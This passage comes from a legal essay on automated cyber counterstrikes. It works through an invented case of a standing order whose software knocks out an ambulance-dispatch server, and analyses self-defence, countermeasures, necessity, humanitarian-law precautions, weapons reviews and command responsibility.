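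Congress may set firmer terms. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. It would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also turn the directive's review process into law. Its protection for people who rely on a foreign server would depend on whether disabling that server counts as a use of force.

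Pentagon officials have been more cautious about cyber automation than the doctrine's chapter on the future. In *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (2026), Sutton told a House committee in April that AI would automate cyber work in "lower risk areas" and free skilled operators for harder tasks. In *Remarks of Katherine Sutton* (2026), a speech on Capitol Hill three months later, she called for a move from human speed to machine speed in defending military networks. She still treated autonomous cyber defence as an unsolved problem, and asked how it could protect systems reliably without creating new risks inside them. Her question did not cover strikes outside the military's own networks.

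## When a State may strike back in peacetime

An order can be valid under the general's national law and still authorise a strike that breaks international law. Outside armed conflict, a State that has struck a computer abroad can justify the strike mainly as self-defence against an armed attack, as a countermeasure, or on a plea of necessity. It must meet every condition of the ground it relies on.

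The rules come from the UN Charter, customary international law, and the articles on State responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Tallinn Manual 2.0, which a group of experts published in 2017, is an influential but non-binding account of how these rules apply to cyber operations. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) points out that the manual mentions software that can operate autonomously but does not examine the legal consequences. Schmitt, who directed the manual, later examined them in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and the international law of sovereignty and intervention* (2020). He concluded that the rules stay the same when software launches the strike, but that unpredictable software makes a breach more likely.

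### Whether the strike breaks a rule at all

A State needs a justification only for an act that would otherwise be unlawful. A strike by a military unit's system counts as the State's own act, so it needs a justification if it would otherwise breach an obligation to another State. Three obligations are relevant. A State may not use force against another State. It may not intervene, which means coercing another State in matters that State is free to decide for itself. It must also respect other States' sovereignty, their authority over their own territory.

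States disagree most about sovereignty. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then the British Attorney General, said that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids interference in another State's networks. On that view a cyber operation is unlawful only if it breaks some other recognised rule, such as the bans on force and intervention. France declared in 2019 that another State breaches French sovereignty if it carries out any cyberattack on French systems or produces any effect on French territory by digital means.

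Other governments hold positions between these two. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, an Australian Army research paper, reports that Iran's view is close to the French one. New Zealand accepts that sovereignty is a rule, but does not accept that every intrusion or every effect on another State's territory breaks it. Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports Thailand's 2025 position that an operation short of force can still be an internationally wrongful act.

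More States have now stated a view, but the disagreement remains. At the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the European Union counted over 100 States that had published positions, alone or through bodies such as the African Union. Switzerland, speaking there for 33 States, still listed sovereignty, due diligence and self-defence among the subjects that need discussion.

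Most States that accept sovereignty as a rule agree that causing physical damage or injury on another State's territory breaches it. Schmitt adds permanent loss of a system's function, but finds little agreement about less serious effects. Interfering with an inherently governmental function, such as holding elections or collecting taxes, can breach sovereignty even if it causes no damage. Running an ambulance service may be such a function where the State provides the service.

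Disabling a server for an hour would therefore fall in the disputed area. Nearly every State that accepts a rule of sovereignty would consider the strike in the invented case a breach, because it caused deaths. The general did not intend them, but a breach of sovereignty requires no intent. Intervention does require intent, and the strike was probably not intervention because nobody was trying to coerce the third State.

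The deaths could also make the strike a use of force, which States judge mainly by an operation's scale and effects. Neither countermeasures nor necessity can justify force, so a strike that the general's lawyers had classed as a mild interruption could lose both defences because of what was running on the server.

### Self-defence against an armed attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a State's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. The International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, while the United States maintains that any unlawful use of force is enough. The clear examples of cyber operations that would qualify involve deaths. New Zealand cites an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and causes serious damage and loss of life, and Britain cites interference with air traffic control that brings down an airliner.

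States do not agree on whether a cyberattack that does great harm without killing anyone or breaking anything counts as an armed attack, as the Dutch government acknowledged in 2019. France would count attacks that cause considerable economic damage, or that make critical infrastructure fail with significant consequences.

Force in self-defence must also be necessary, so a State cannot use it if blocking the traffic or some other peaceful step would deal with the attack. It must be proportionate, which here means no more force than is needed to end the attack. The defender does not first have to demand that the attacker stop.

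Whether the attack must come from a State is disputed. The International Court has tied self-defence to attacks by a State or on its behalf, and France agrees. The Netherlands and the United States accept self-defence against armed groups acting alone. Many States also accept it on the territory of a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop such a group. An automated system would need to apply whichever view its government holds. The wider view is no easier to automate, because network traffic does not show whether a host government is unwilling to help, and normally somebody has to ask that government.

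In the invented case, the malware attack was probably not grave enough to justify self-defence. It was wiping a military network, which is serious, but nothing suggests that it had killed anyone or was about to. If the designers had set the system's threshold for an armed attack too low, that would be a mistake about the law, and Schmitt has no doubt that such a mistake, even an honest one, does not excuse the State.

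### Countermeasures

Most hostile cyber operations fall short of an armed attack, and a State's usual legal recourse against them is a countermeasure. This is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, meant to make another State stop a breach of international law or repair the harm. The International Law Commission (2001) set out the conditions for countermeasures in articles 49 to 53, with a commentary on each.

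The first condition is a wrongful act attributable to a State. An attack by hackers is attributable to a State if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but not if they are criminals acting for themselves, however much damage they do. Identifying the attacking machine is therefore not enough to establish that a State is responsible.

Only the injured State has a clear right to respond. The legal scholar Delerue found that only six of the States that have addressed countermeasures taken on an injured State's behalf unequivocally supported some form of them. A standing order that covers attacks on an ally's network therefore has a much weaker legal basis than one that covers only attacks on the State's own network.

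The countermeasure must aim at the responsible State and seek compliance, not punishment. It need not hit the machine behind the attack or be a cyber operation. The Government of Japan also holds that the response may use different means from the original wrong. The injured State could therefore target a government system whose other uses it had studied for months, instead of the server that sent the malware, which may belong to a victim.

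Proportionality means something different here than in self-defence. The effects of the response must be commensurate with the injury, given the seriousness of the breach and the rights at stake. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately when it diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project, because the diversion deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river. Judging whether a cyber response is proportionate therefore involves more than comparing the number of computers disabled on each side.

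States should also choose reversible measures as far as possible, and end them once the responsible State complies. Under the commentary, some unavoidable lasting damage is acceptable, but irreparable harm to the responsible State could amount to punishment. Cutting a server off for ten minutes fits the reversibility condition better than erasing it.

### Demand, notice and urgency

The steps required before a countermeasure are the hardest to fit into a fast response. Under Article 52, the injured State must first call on the responsible State to stop and make reparation, notify it of the decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. The injured State may skip the notice and the offer when urgent countermeasures are necessary to preserve its rights, but the article's text makes no such exception for the initial demand.

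Read literally, the rule requires a demand to the hostile State even in urgent cases, so a system that strikes 40 seconds into a wholly unexpected attack breaks it. A government can partly solve this by making the demand in advance. The International Law Commission notes that a State which has already made its claim during negotiations need not repeat it. If the hostile State's campaign had been running for months, the defender could have delivered the demand on the day the general signed the standing order. It is less certain that a demand about earlier attacks would cover a new attack of a different kind.

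France, the Netherlands and the United States reject a duty to give notice that would let the target prepare, and Britain objects that notice could reveal secret capabilities. Schmitt thinks these positions leave room for automated countermeasures if the State can argue convincingly that it had to act without warning. His example is an operation against critical infrastructure that the defender can defeat only by exploiting an unknown flaw in the other State's systems. The argument is much weaker when isolating a few infected machines would have given the defender enough time to send a warning.

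### The plea of necessity

A State can invoke necessity without attributing the cyber operation to another State, and the plea can excuse an act that harms a State that did nothing wrong. Its conditions are correspondingly strict. Under article 25, the act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other State or of the international community.

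In 1967, the British government bombed the Torrey Canyon, an oil tanker wrecked outside British territorial waters, to burn the remaining oil before it reached the coast. Britain acted only after other remedies had failed, and no government protested. Lawyers treat the episode as an example of necessity, although Britain did not offer a legal justification at the time.

The "only way" requirement means that the plea fails if a lawful alternative exists, even one that costs more or is less convenient. A military that could have taken its own network offline for a day would have to explain why that would not have stopped the wiping. The State is not the sole judge of the danger, and it cannot rely on the plea if it contributed substantially to the situation. It may also owe compensation for the losses it caused.

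Schmitt warns against treating every attack on critical infrastructure as a case of necessity. The essential interest is what the infrastructure provides, such as electricity or safe drinking water, and an attack on a power company's billing system might not endanger it. A system that only checks whether the victim is on an official list of critical infrastructure would treat that attack the same as one that cut off the power.

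### Acting before the damage

States also disagree about whether they may act before an attack has caused harm. Customary international law allows self-defence against an imminent armed attack when the need is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States proposed extending this right to more distant threats, but most governments rejected the idea.

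Australia is one of the few States that have said how anticipatory self-defence applies to cyber operations. In 2017 George Brandis, then its Attorney-General, said that a State may act when the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the victim would otherwise lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively. His example was a cyber operation that an attacker could launch in a split second and that could cause large-scale loss of life.

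Someone must still establish that the attacker is committed to an attack, even when the lack of time to deliberate might seem to favour software. The Australian Army paper illustrates the difficulty with a fictional defensive system called Chaos, which finds a hostile State's malware in the controls of dams and power stations during a political crisis. To tell whether the malware is there for espionage, as a threat, or for an attack that night, Chaos would have to assess relations between the two governments. In most such cases, deleting the malware would remove the danger, so force would not be necessary.

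Japan has gone further than any other State in setting out how to act early against threats below the level of an armed attack. According to The Record, its active cyber defence law, whose powers to neutralise hostile servers took effect on 1 October 2026, lets the authorities act before any malicious activity has taken place. The measures can range from removing malware to shutting down a machine.

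The legal basis for such early action is narrow. *The International Legal Framework for Japan's Active Cyber Defense* (Kurosaki, 2023) gives countermeasures and necessity an important role because it is hard to predict when an operation will breach another State's rights. But a countermeasure must respond to a wrongful act that has already happened. An earlier intrusion by the same State might count as one, but renting a new server that has not been used in an attack does not. To act against that server, the government would have to rely on necessity or keep the effect too slight to breach sovereignty.

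Japan requires human review where these judgements arise. An independent oversight commission gives the final permission for pre-emptive measures, as The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats* reports. If the target is abroad, the authorities must first consult the foreign minister, according to Báo Mới's *Nhật Bản sẵn sàng vô hiệu hóa nguồn phát động tấn công*, although the computer's administrator normally hears only afterwards. The general's order has no step for checking whose territory the server is on. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said on 26 October that her government would keep pre-emptive measures among its options after a string of data breaches (Jiji Press' *Takaichi Says Active Cyber Defense Will Be Used Strategically*).

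### What the order can settle beforehand

A standing order can settle some of these conditions months ahead, but others depend on facts that do not yet exist when the order is written, or on a judgement about those facts.

| Condition | Self-defence | Countermeasures | Necessity | Time of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Armed attack | Breach of an obligation owed to the injured State | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | Judgement, on facts at launch |
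| Attribution to a State | Disputed | Required | Not required | Facts at launch, often with judgement |
| Necessity (other means) | Peaceful means would not work | Must serve to induce compliance | No other way | Facts at launch, then judgement |
| Proportionality | No more force than ending the attack requires | Commensurate with the injury | No serious impairment of another State's essential interest | Judgement; the order can cap the effect |
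| Prior demand or notice | None to the attacker | Demand, notice and offer to negotiate; urgency can excuse the last two | None | Demand at signing, for a known campaign; urgency at launch |
| Reversibility | Not a separate condition | As far as possible | Not a separate condition | At signing, through the list of permitted effects |

Limits on target and effect would therefore have strengthened the legal position of the general's order too. A formal demand to the hostile State beforehand would also have helped, and neither step would have slowed the software.

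The Australian Army paper argues that some of the remaining judgements, above all whether an incident is an armed attack, are too political to program. AI systems can now read diplomatic reports and offer an assessment, so the obstacle is not purely technical. When a government decides whether to call an incident an armed attack, it also decides whether to claim a right to use force, which it may prefer not to do even when the facts would support the claim. This gives the government a good reason to keep the decision, though software can advise on it.

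### When the system blames the wrong State

The law on mistaken attribution is strictest for countermeasures. The International Law Commission says that a State taking them "acts at its peril" and may be responsible for its own wrongful act if its assessment is wrong. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts agreed, because they wanted to keep countermeasures from proliferating and to avoid the escalation that could follow. A minority would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake, arguing that States must be able to defend themselves against attacks of every size.

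The same experts accepted that a reasonable mistake about the need for force excuses a State that uses it in self-defence, since failing to answer a real armed attack can be disastrous. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic found some State practice that supports this view. The International Court's 2003 judgment in the Oil Platforms case, between Iran and the United States, seems to conflict with it.

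Schmitt would excuse a mistake only where the rule the State broke requires intent. Otherwise the victim would bear the loss with no right to reparation. He adds that the less control a State keeps over an operation, the more reasonable it is for that State to bear the risk. His argument is especially persuasive for a standing order, because a State that automates its response decides beforehand how much error to accept.

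An invented calculation shows how large that error can be. Suppose that a military faces 1,000 serious incidents, of which 100 come from State A. Its system names State A in 95% of those 100, and also wrongly names State A in 3% of the other 900. If the system strikes back whenever it names State A, the results are:

- correct counterattacks: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- wrong counterattacks: 900 × 0.03 = 27
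- share that hit the wrong party: 27 ÷ (95 + 27) = 22%

The system is right about whether State A was responsible in 968 of the 1,000 incidents, so its supplier could truthfully advertise accuracy of almost 97%. But more than one counterattack in five would be a mistake, because incidents from elsewhere outnumber State A's by nine to one, and even a small error rate among them produces many wrong strikes.

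Other groups can deliberately make this worse by imitating State A's code and routes. If they raise the 3% to 10%, the system launches 90 wrong counterattacks alongside the 95 correct ones, so 49% of its counterattacks hit the wrong party.

The share of counterattacks that are wrong also depends on how many of the incidents State A is behind at the time. If it were behind 500 of the 1,000, the original error rates would give 475 correct counterattacks and 15 wrong ones, or about 3% of the total. Requiring an advance finding of a campaign, as section 1642 does, can therefore sharply reduce the share of wrong counterattacks, unless others use the campaign to disguise their own attacks.

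To bring the wrong share down to 5% in the original example, the system could make only five false accusations in 900 incidents, an error rate of about 0.6%. Operators could move towards that rate by requiring more confidence before a strike, but the system would then miss more real attacks by State A. Operators would also struggle to prove that they had reached it, because measuring so low a rate requires many past incidents in which the attacker is known for certain, and that is seldom the case for serious State operations.

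Under the strict rule for countermeasures, all 27 wrong strikes would be unlawful if they breached the target's rights, even if the engineers had been careful. The 95 correct strikes would meet the attribution requirement but would still have to meet the others. If the State claimed self-defence instead, it might argue that each mistake was reasonable given the evidence available in those seconds. That argument is harder to make if its own tests had already shown that a fifth of the strikes would hit the wrong party. International law has no agreed percentage for how certain a State must be, but Schmitt thinks a lawful countermeasure would require relatively high certainty about which State was responsible.

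The system in the invented case used the same method for its second strike as for its first, so if imitated code had misled it at 02:14, the same code could mislead it again at 02:50.

### A server in a third State

In the peacetime version, the first strike would have been unlawful even with perfect attribution, because a countermeasure excuses only the breach of obligations owed to the State that committed the original wrong. The hostile State might have had no ground for complaint, but the third State kept its full rights over what happened on its territory.

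The International Law Commission accepts that countermeasures can have incidental effects on others. For example, if a State suspends a trade agreement, foreign companies may lose business or go bankrupt. The case of the ambulance server differs because the system targeted a machine inside the third State, which has its own right to have its sovereignty respected.

The defender could take countermeasures against the third State only if that State had itself broken an obligation. Many governments hold that a State must not knowingly let others use its territory for harmful cyber operations, a duty known as due diligence. Japan treats this duty as binding, and at the United Nations meeting in 2026 South Africa said that a State must act once notified of harmful activity coming from its territory. Nobody had notified the third State, so unless it already knew what the server was doing, it had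 not failed in any duty.

Necessity can justify harm to an innocent State, but here it probably fails on two conditions. The defenders could have isolated the infected machines, so the strike was not the only way to protect the network. The strike also cut off emergency care for a whole region, and that care is very likely an essential interest of the third State. The system had no information about the ambulances, but this does not affect either condition.

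Under Britain's view of sovereignty, the third State would have one less complaint, but the strike might still be a use of force because of the deaths. If it was, only self-defence could justify it, and the defender had probably not suffered the armed attack that self-defence requires. Even if it had, it had no evidence that the third State was unwilling or unable to help. On most States' views, the defender broke the law and owes the third State reparation, whoever sent the malware.

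The second strike is even harder to defend, because there was time in the nineteen minutes before it to ask the third State's authorities to deal with the second server. The authorities might have stopped the malicious program and left everything else on the machine running.

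## What the law of armed conflict requires before launch

In the wartime version of the invented case, the two States are already fighting, so the general does not have to show that the malware amounted to an armed attack or send the enemy a demand before striking back. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how each State may strike. Its main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and some other countries never joined it, but its basic rules on targets, civilian harm and precautions also bind them as customary law.

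### When disabling a server is an attack

Most of these rules apply only to an "attack". Article 49 of the Protocol defines this as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or defence", so a counterattack can be an attack too. Lawyers judge violence by its consequences, and they agree that an operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to kill or injure people, or to damage or destroy objects. They disagree about whether an operation that only stops a system from working is an attack.

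Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, counted 24 States whose published positions mention what counts as an attack. Six require physical harm for an operation to qualify, twelve take a wider view that can include disabling a system, and six have not settled the point. Israel, in the first group, counts a loss of function only if physical damage causes it or is expected to result from it, as when cutting the power to a military airfield would make an aircraft crash. Japan, in the second group, gives loss of function at medical institutions as an example of an attack.

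The number of States holding each view depends partly on how New Zealand is classified. Its definition of an attack includes loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss and class the position as narrow, while *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an online guide from NATO CCDCOE, a research centre in Tallinn, groups New Zealand with the wider view. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which also takes the wider view, urged States at the United Nations in July 2026 to strengthen their shared understanding of the law, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026).

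States are also divided over whether data is an "object" that an operation can damage. Of the eleven that have addressed the question, seven say it is, two say it is not and two are undecided. The seven would regard erasing the ambulance service's records as damage in itself.

Anyone who knew that the server in the invented case dispatched ambulances would have expected deaths, so the strike is an attack on either view. But the system did not know this, and on the narrow view the reasoning becomes circular. The duty to check what else a server does applies to attacks, but whether the strike is an attack may depend on what the check would find. The test of reasonable expectation helps a little, because it covers foreseeable harm that nobody foresaw. A system allowed to disable any server will foreseeably disable a vital one eventually, though this is weaker than foreseeing harm from a particular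 strike.

The wider view avoids the circular reasoning and suits automated strikes better, because software can detect that it is about to disable a machine without having data on who depends on it. A government that holds the narrow view could still adopt the wider one as policy for its automated systems.

Article 57 also covers operations short of an attack, because it requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. The Tallinn Manual interprets this as a duty to stay aware of the situation both while preparing an operation and throughout it. An order that nobody has looked at for five months is hard to reconcile with that duty.

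### Who owes the duties, and when

The Protocol places the main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When governments negotiated the text, Switzerland complained that these words could burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) concludes from the negotiations that the phrase covers every level of command, including commanders who deploy autonomous systems. On this reading, the general and the planning staff had these duties from the day of the order, although they could not carry out all of them that day.

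*Distinction* means directing attacks only at military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if disabling it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Planners can identify an enemy air-defence network months ahead, but a civilian server that the enemy uses for one night is a military objective only because of that use. A person or a machine therefore has to check at launch whether the enemy is using it.

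*Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing the means and methods that minimize civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, explains that a step is feasible if it is practicable given cost, technical limits and tactical needs, so not every possible step is feasible. Planners can decide beforehand which records the system consults and which effects it tries first, but the system can apply those choices only once it has a target.

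*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage depend on the particular strike. A commander can set a limit on harm months earlier, for example by ruling out any strike expected to endanger life, but the limit works only if a person or system estimates the harm at launch.

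The duty to *cancel or suspend* an attack applies when it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Nobody can perform this duty in advance, but engineers can design a system so that it can be performed when the time comes. Jensen says that an autonomous system must be able to stop in response to outside evidence as well as evidence it gathers itself. A cyber strike that takes effect in a fraction of a second cannot be called back, just as a fired shell cannot, so the duty matters most before launch and between strikes.

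### Whether a person must judge each strike

Jensen thinks the debate about how much human control a weapon needs distracts from whether it selects and attacks targets lawfully. He reads article 57 as requiring an analysis, but not requiring a human to carry it out. He would hold weapons to the best possible application of the law rather than the best a human could achieve. He also points out that States have discussed autonomous weapons for years without agreeing that the law requires human judgement. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the rules but should not be an end in itself.

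Jensen borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot flies to a target hidden by bad weather. The pilot relies on the superiors who approved the target, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system, and does no legal analysis of their own. Control over the strike is already spread among many people and machines.

The comparison does not apply to the general's order, because in Ekelhof's example a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed that very target before the flight. Nobody at any level had examined the ambulance server. Jensen could reply that the software must then examine the target, and that the military must establish beforehand that it can. His position is therefore stricter than it first appears, and it would not excuse the general's system, which had no information about civilian harm and so could not weigh it.

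The ICRC takes the opposite view in a passage that Jensen quotes. It holds that the rules require the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make judgements about the particular context, and that designers must make AI systems that allow combatants to do so. Proportionality is the clearest case, because there is no common scale for civilian lives and military advantage.

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian suggests that the rules may be vague on purpose, to leave room for context and to let others challenge a commander's reasoning afterwards. He doubts that a system could learn proportionality from examples, because the examples would need precise labels that the rules do not supply. That doubt is weaker in 2026, when AI systems can work from a written description of a situation. His point about challenging a decision still holds, because someone has to be there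 to defend it.

Requiring human judgement may achieve little if the person has only seconds to decide. Margulies warns of automation bias, people's tendency to overrate the accuracy of technology. An officer who saw "hostile server, 97% confidence" at 02:14 would probably approve the strike. If the screen did not mention ambulances, the approval would identify who authorised the strike without adding any information to the decision.

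Jensen has the better argument on the text, which does not say that a person must weigh civilian harm. But the duties fall on people, who cannot meet them by leaving the decision to software without limiting what it can decide. A general who wants software to weigh civilian harm should be able to say, when signing the order, how much harm the order could lead to, and the general in the invented case could not have done so.

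### Precautions for a system that acts in seconds

Margulies accepts that a machine may have to respond within seconds and sets out four precautions that would make this lawful: reconnaissance, coordination, repairs and review. These come before or after the strike, so they do not delay it.

In *reconnaissance*, the State maps a likely adversary's networks before any attack, using espionage where feasible. Without a map, the system cannot target accurately or avoid excessive damage. Margulies would treat a State's decision to use the system as evidence of disproportionality if the State has no map and cannot be reasonably certain the system will avoid such damage.

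*Coordination* means that more than one algorithm, machine or sensor examines the evidence, so one can catch another's mistakes. Margulies cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose software relied on a single sensor. When that sensor exaggerated the risk of a stall, the software pushed the nose down, leading to two fatal crashes.

Afterwards, the State helps to repair unintended damage, for instance by supplying a software patch. If the recipient is an enemy, the help goes through a neutral organisation. Independent reviewers with technical knowledge then study how the system performed, partly by changing its inputs to see which ones affect the result.

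Margulies acknowledges that some of this goes beyond existing law and describes what the law should be. He considers repairs the largest departure from existing law and the hardest to put into practice. His argument is stronger in wartime than in peacetime, because article 57 already requires feasible precautions in attack.

Reconnaissance maps go out of date. An enemy can take over a new server an hour before using it, and a health authority can move ambulance dispatch to another machine overnight. Coordination is also limited, because extra checks help only when their errors are unrelated. If two programs each miss the civilian service on 10% of the servers that host one, and their errors are independent, both will miss it on 1%. But if both consult the same incomplete register, the second may catch nothing the first missed.

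A military could allow automatic strikes only against servers it has recently mapped and send every other case to a person. This would slow its response to attacks from unfamiliar machines, but those are also the machines whose other users it knows least about.

### Reviewing the weapon beforehand

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a State that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. NATO CCDCOE's *Scenario 10* notes that for cyber capabilities this duty begins at the early stages of study and development, and that no current rule specifically bans any of them. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes a narrower duty on States outside the Protocol. The United States has said it will review cyber capabilities that are weapons. But each State decides for itself what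 counts as a weapon and need not review a tool that falls outside its definition.

An ordinary weapons review is easy to pass. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, and presume that the armed forces will use it lawfully. According to Margulies, a weapon passes if reviewers can find some lawful use for it.

Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, Australian specialists in weapons law, argue in a chapter of the Liivoja and Väljataga collection that this presumption fails once software takes part in targeting. They propose a single review in which reviewers would first examine the system itself, as they would a missile, and then its use, by testing whether the system can apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in the situations it is meant for.

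Tattersall and Copeland want reviewers to focus on whether the code's effects are predictable, including harmful effects that are unintended but foreseeable. Reading the code would not be enough, because similar code can have very different effects on different machines. Designers would turn legal standards into measurable thresholds, such as 98 or 99% certainty that a target is a military objective. Tattersall and Copeland expect militaries to set these thresholds above the legal minimum for now.

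Tests can still miss what a system has learned. Margulies describes a medical model that ranked pneumonia patients by urgency and rated those with asthma as low risk. These patients had done well in the past because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, but the model did not account for that treatment. Researchers found the error only by comparing the model's results with the data behind them. A cyber system could produce the same kind of error if its records showed that disabling emergency-service computers had never hurt anyone, but this was only because operators had always moved the services elsewhere first.

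A system that learns or receives updates may also differ from the version reviewers tested. States must repeat the review after a substantial modification, but a program that adapts as it works may change its methods constantly. Jevglevskaja (2021), in *Challenges to Article 36 Reviews Posed by (Autonomous) Cyber Capabilities*, lists when a capability counts as "new" among the most pressing problems for such reviews. Tattersall and Copeland add that a new kind of target may call for another review even if the code stays the same, because the effects may differ. Operations seldom supply the evidence a new review would need, because a cyber tool built for one task is unlikely to send back data. A military could at least stop the system from learning between reviews, or withdraw it for testing after a set amount of change.

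A test score measures a system's performance across many servers, so even a thorough review cannot guarantee that the system will be right about the next one. A system that is right about 99% of 1,000 test servers is wrong about ten, and an enemy who discovers what those ten have in common can use more servers like them. A high score for recognising military objectives also does not show who else depends on those objectives.

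Tattersall and Copeland's partial answer is to confine the system to cases that do not require hard judgements. It might attack only a narrow category of objects, or only when there is little or no risk to civilians. They describe this as bringing the human decision forward to the moment the military releases the system. That description fits only a narrowly drawn order, and the general's order was not narrow.

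### One server with two uses

If an enemy unit was using the server to send the malware, as the system had determined, that use could make the server a military objective even though it also dispatched ambulances. If the system was wrong, it attacked a civilian object.

States that treat data as an object would assess the programs and data on a machine separately, so the dispatch software could remain civilian while the malicious program was a lawful target. Biggio and Kastelic point out that an attacker may then have to strike only the data or program, if this brings a similar advantage with less danger to civilians.

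The dispatch service may also have the special legal protection given to medical services. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) warns that cyber operations that target medical facilities can have particularly serious consequences. Under article 13 of the Protocol, a civilian medical unit loses its protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy and ignores a warning. It is arguable whether a shared server counts as part of such a unit. If it does, a system that never gives warnings could not lawfully strike the server.

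The military advantage was probably small, since the strike might not have saved any machine already infected. Anyone who weighed that against losing ambulance dispatch for a whole region would very probably have found the harm excessive. The State would answer that proportionality depends on the harm expected at the time, and that the system predicted none.

That answer is weak because the system predicted no harm only because it lacked information. If a search of available records would have revealed the dispatch service within seconds, the planners failed to take a feasible precaution by leaving that search out. If no search could have revealed it in time, they could have instructed the system in advance to isolate the infected machines first and refer any server with unknown users to a person. The first strike therefore probably violated the duty to take precautions, however a criminal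 court might later judge the general's own part in it.

The breach is clearer for the second strike. Which checks are feasible depends partly on the time available, and some that are impossible in 40 seconds can be done in 19 minutes. By the second strike, the first server had also been offline for more than half an hour, long enough for someone to start asking what else had stopped working.

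## Command responsibility and control over a machine

A State is responsible for its breaches of the law of armed conflict, but not every breach is a crime. Spadaro (2023) points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that neglecting the precautions in article 57 is not a crime under international law. To charge the general over the ambulance server, a prosecutor would therefore need to identify a war crime, such as an attack on civilians, and a legal basis for connecting the general to it.

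Prosecutors could charge the general directly, as a perpetrator. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a conviction normally requires intent or knowledge, and accepting a risk is not enough. The general did not mean to hit an ambulance service and did not know it was there. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, expect this difficulty whenever software makes its own targeting decisions in a changing environment. They therefore turn to command responsibility, a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control.

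### From Yamashita to article 28

In 1945 a US military commission tried General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines, over atrocities by his troops. Zamani's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* describes the trial as a turning point because it held a commander responsible for crimes he failed to prevent, not only those he ordered. Additional Protocol I included the principle in article 86. The statutes of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda adopted it in the 1990s, and the tribunals' judges developed much of the case law.

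Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governments agreed in 1998, sets out five elements for a military commander:

- The commander had effective control over subordinates.
- Those subordinates committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
- The commander knew of the crime or should have known.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the competent authorities.
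- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

In March 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, its first conviction under this article. He led a Congolese armed movement whose troops murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The Appeals Chamber acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. According to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question*, the majority focused on which measures a commander could reasonably have taken. The trial judgment is still a useful guide to effective control because its account of that element comes from the earlier tribunals.

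Article 28 introduced a causal link that earlier tribunals had not required, and judges disagree about how strong it must be. In the Bemba trial judgment, the ICC (2016) held that the link exists if proper control would have prevented the crimes, but added that the law requires less than this, without saying how much less. Judge Steiner's *Separate Opinion* (2016) would have required a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crimes. Two of the appeal judges saw no need for a causal link. The general would struggle under any of these tests, because an order that excluded servers with unidentified users would have prevented the first strike.

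### The subordinate's crime or the commander's neglect

Lawyers also disagree about what a convicted commander is guilty of. Some say a commander whose soldier murders a prisoner shares responsibility for the murder. Others say the commander is guilty only of neglect, and the murder shows how serious the neglect was. The Yugoslavia tribunal took the second view in its 2005 Halilović judgment, which held a commander responsible "not as though he had committed the crime himself".

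The wording of article 28 supports the opposite view, because it makes commanders "criminally responsible for crimes" that their forces commit. The Bemba trial chamber relied on that wording, but distinguished such a commander from someone who commits the crime and put this liability in a category of its own. Amnesty International's *Making Sense of Command Responsibility* reads article 28 as liability for specific omissions, which combines parts of both views.

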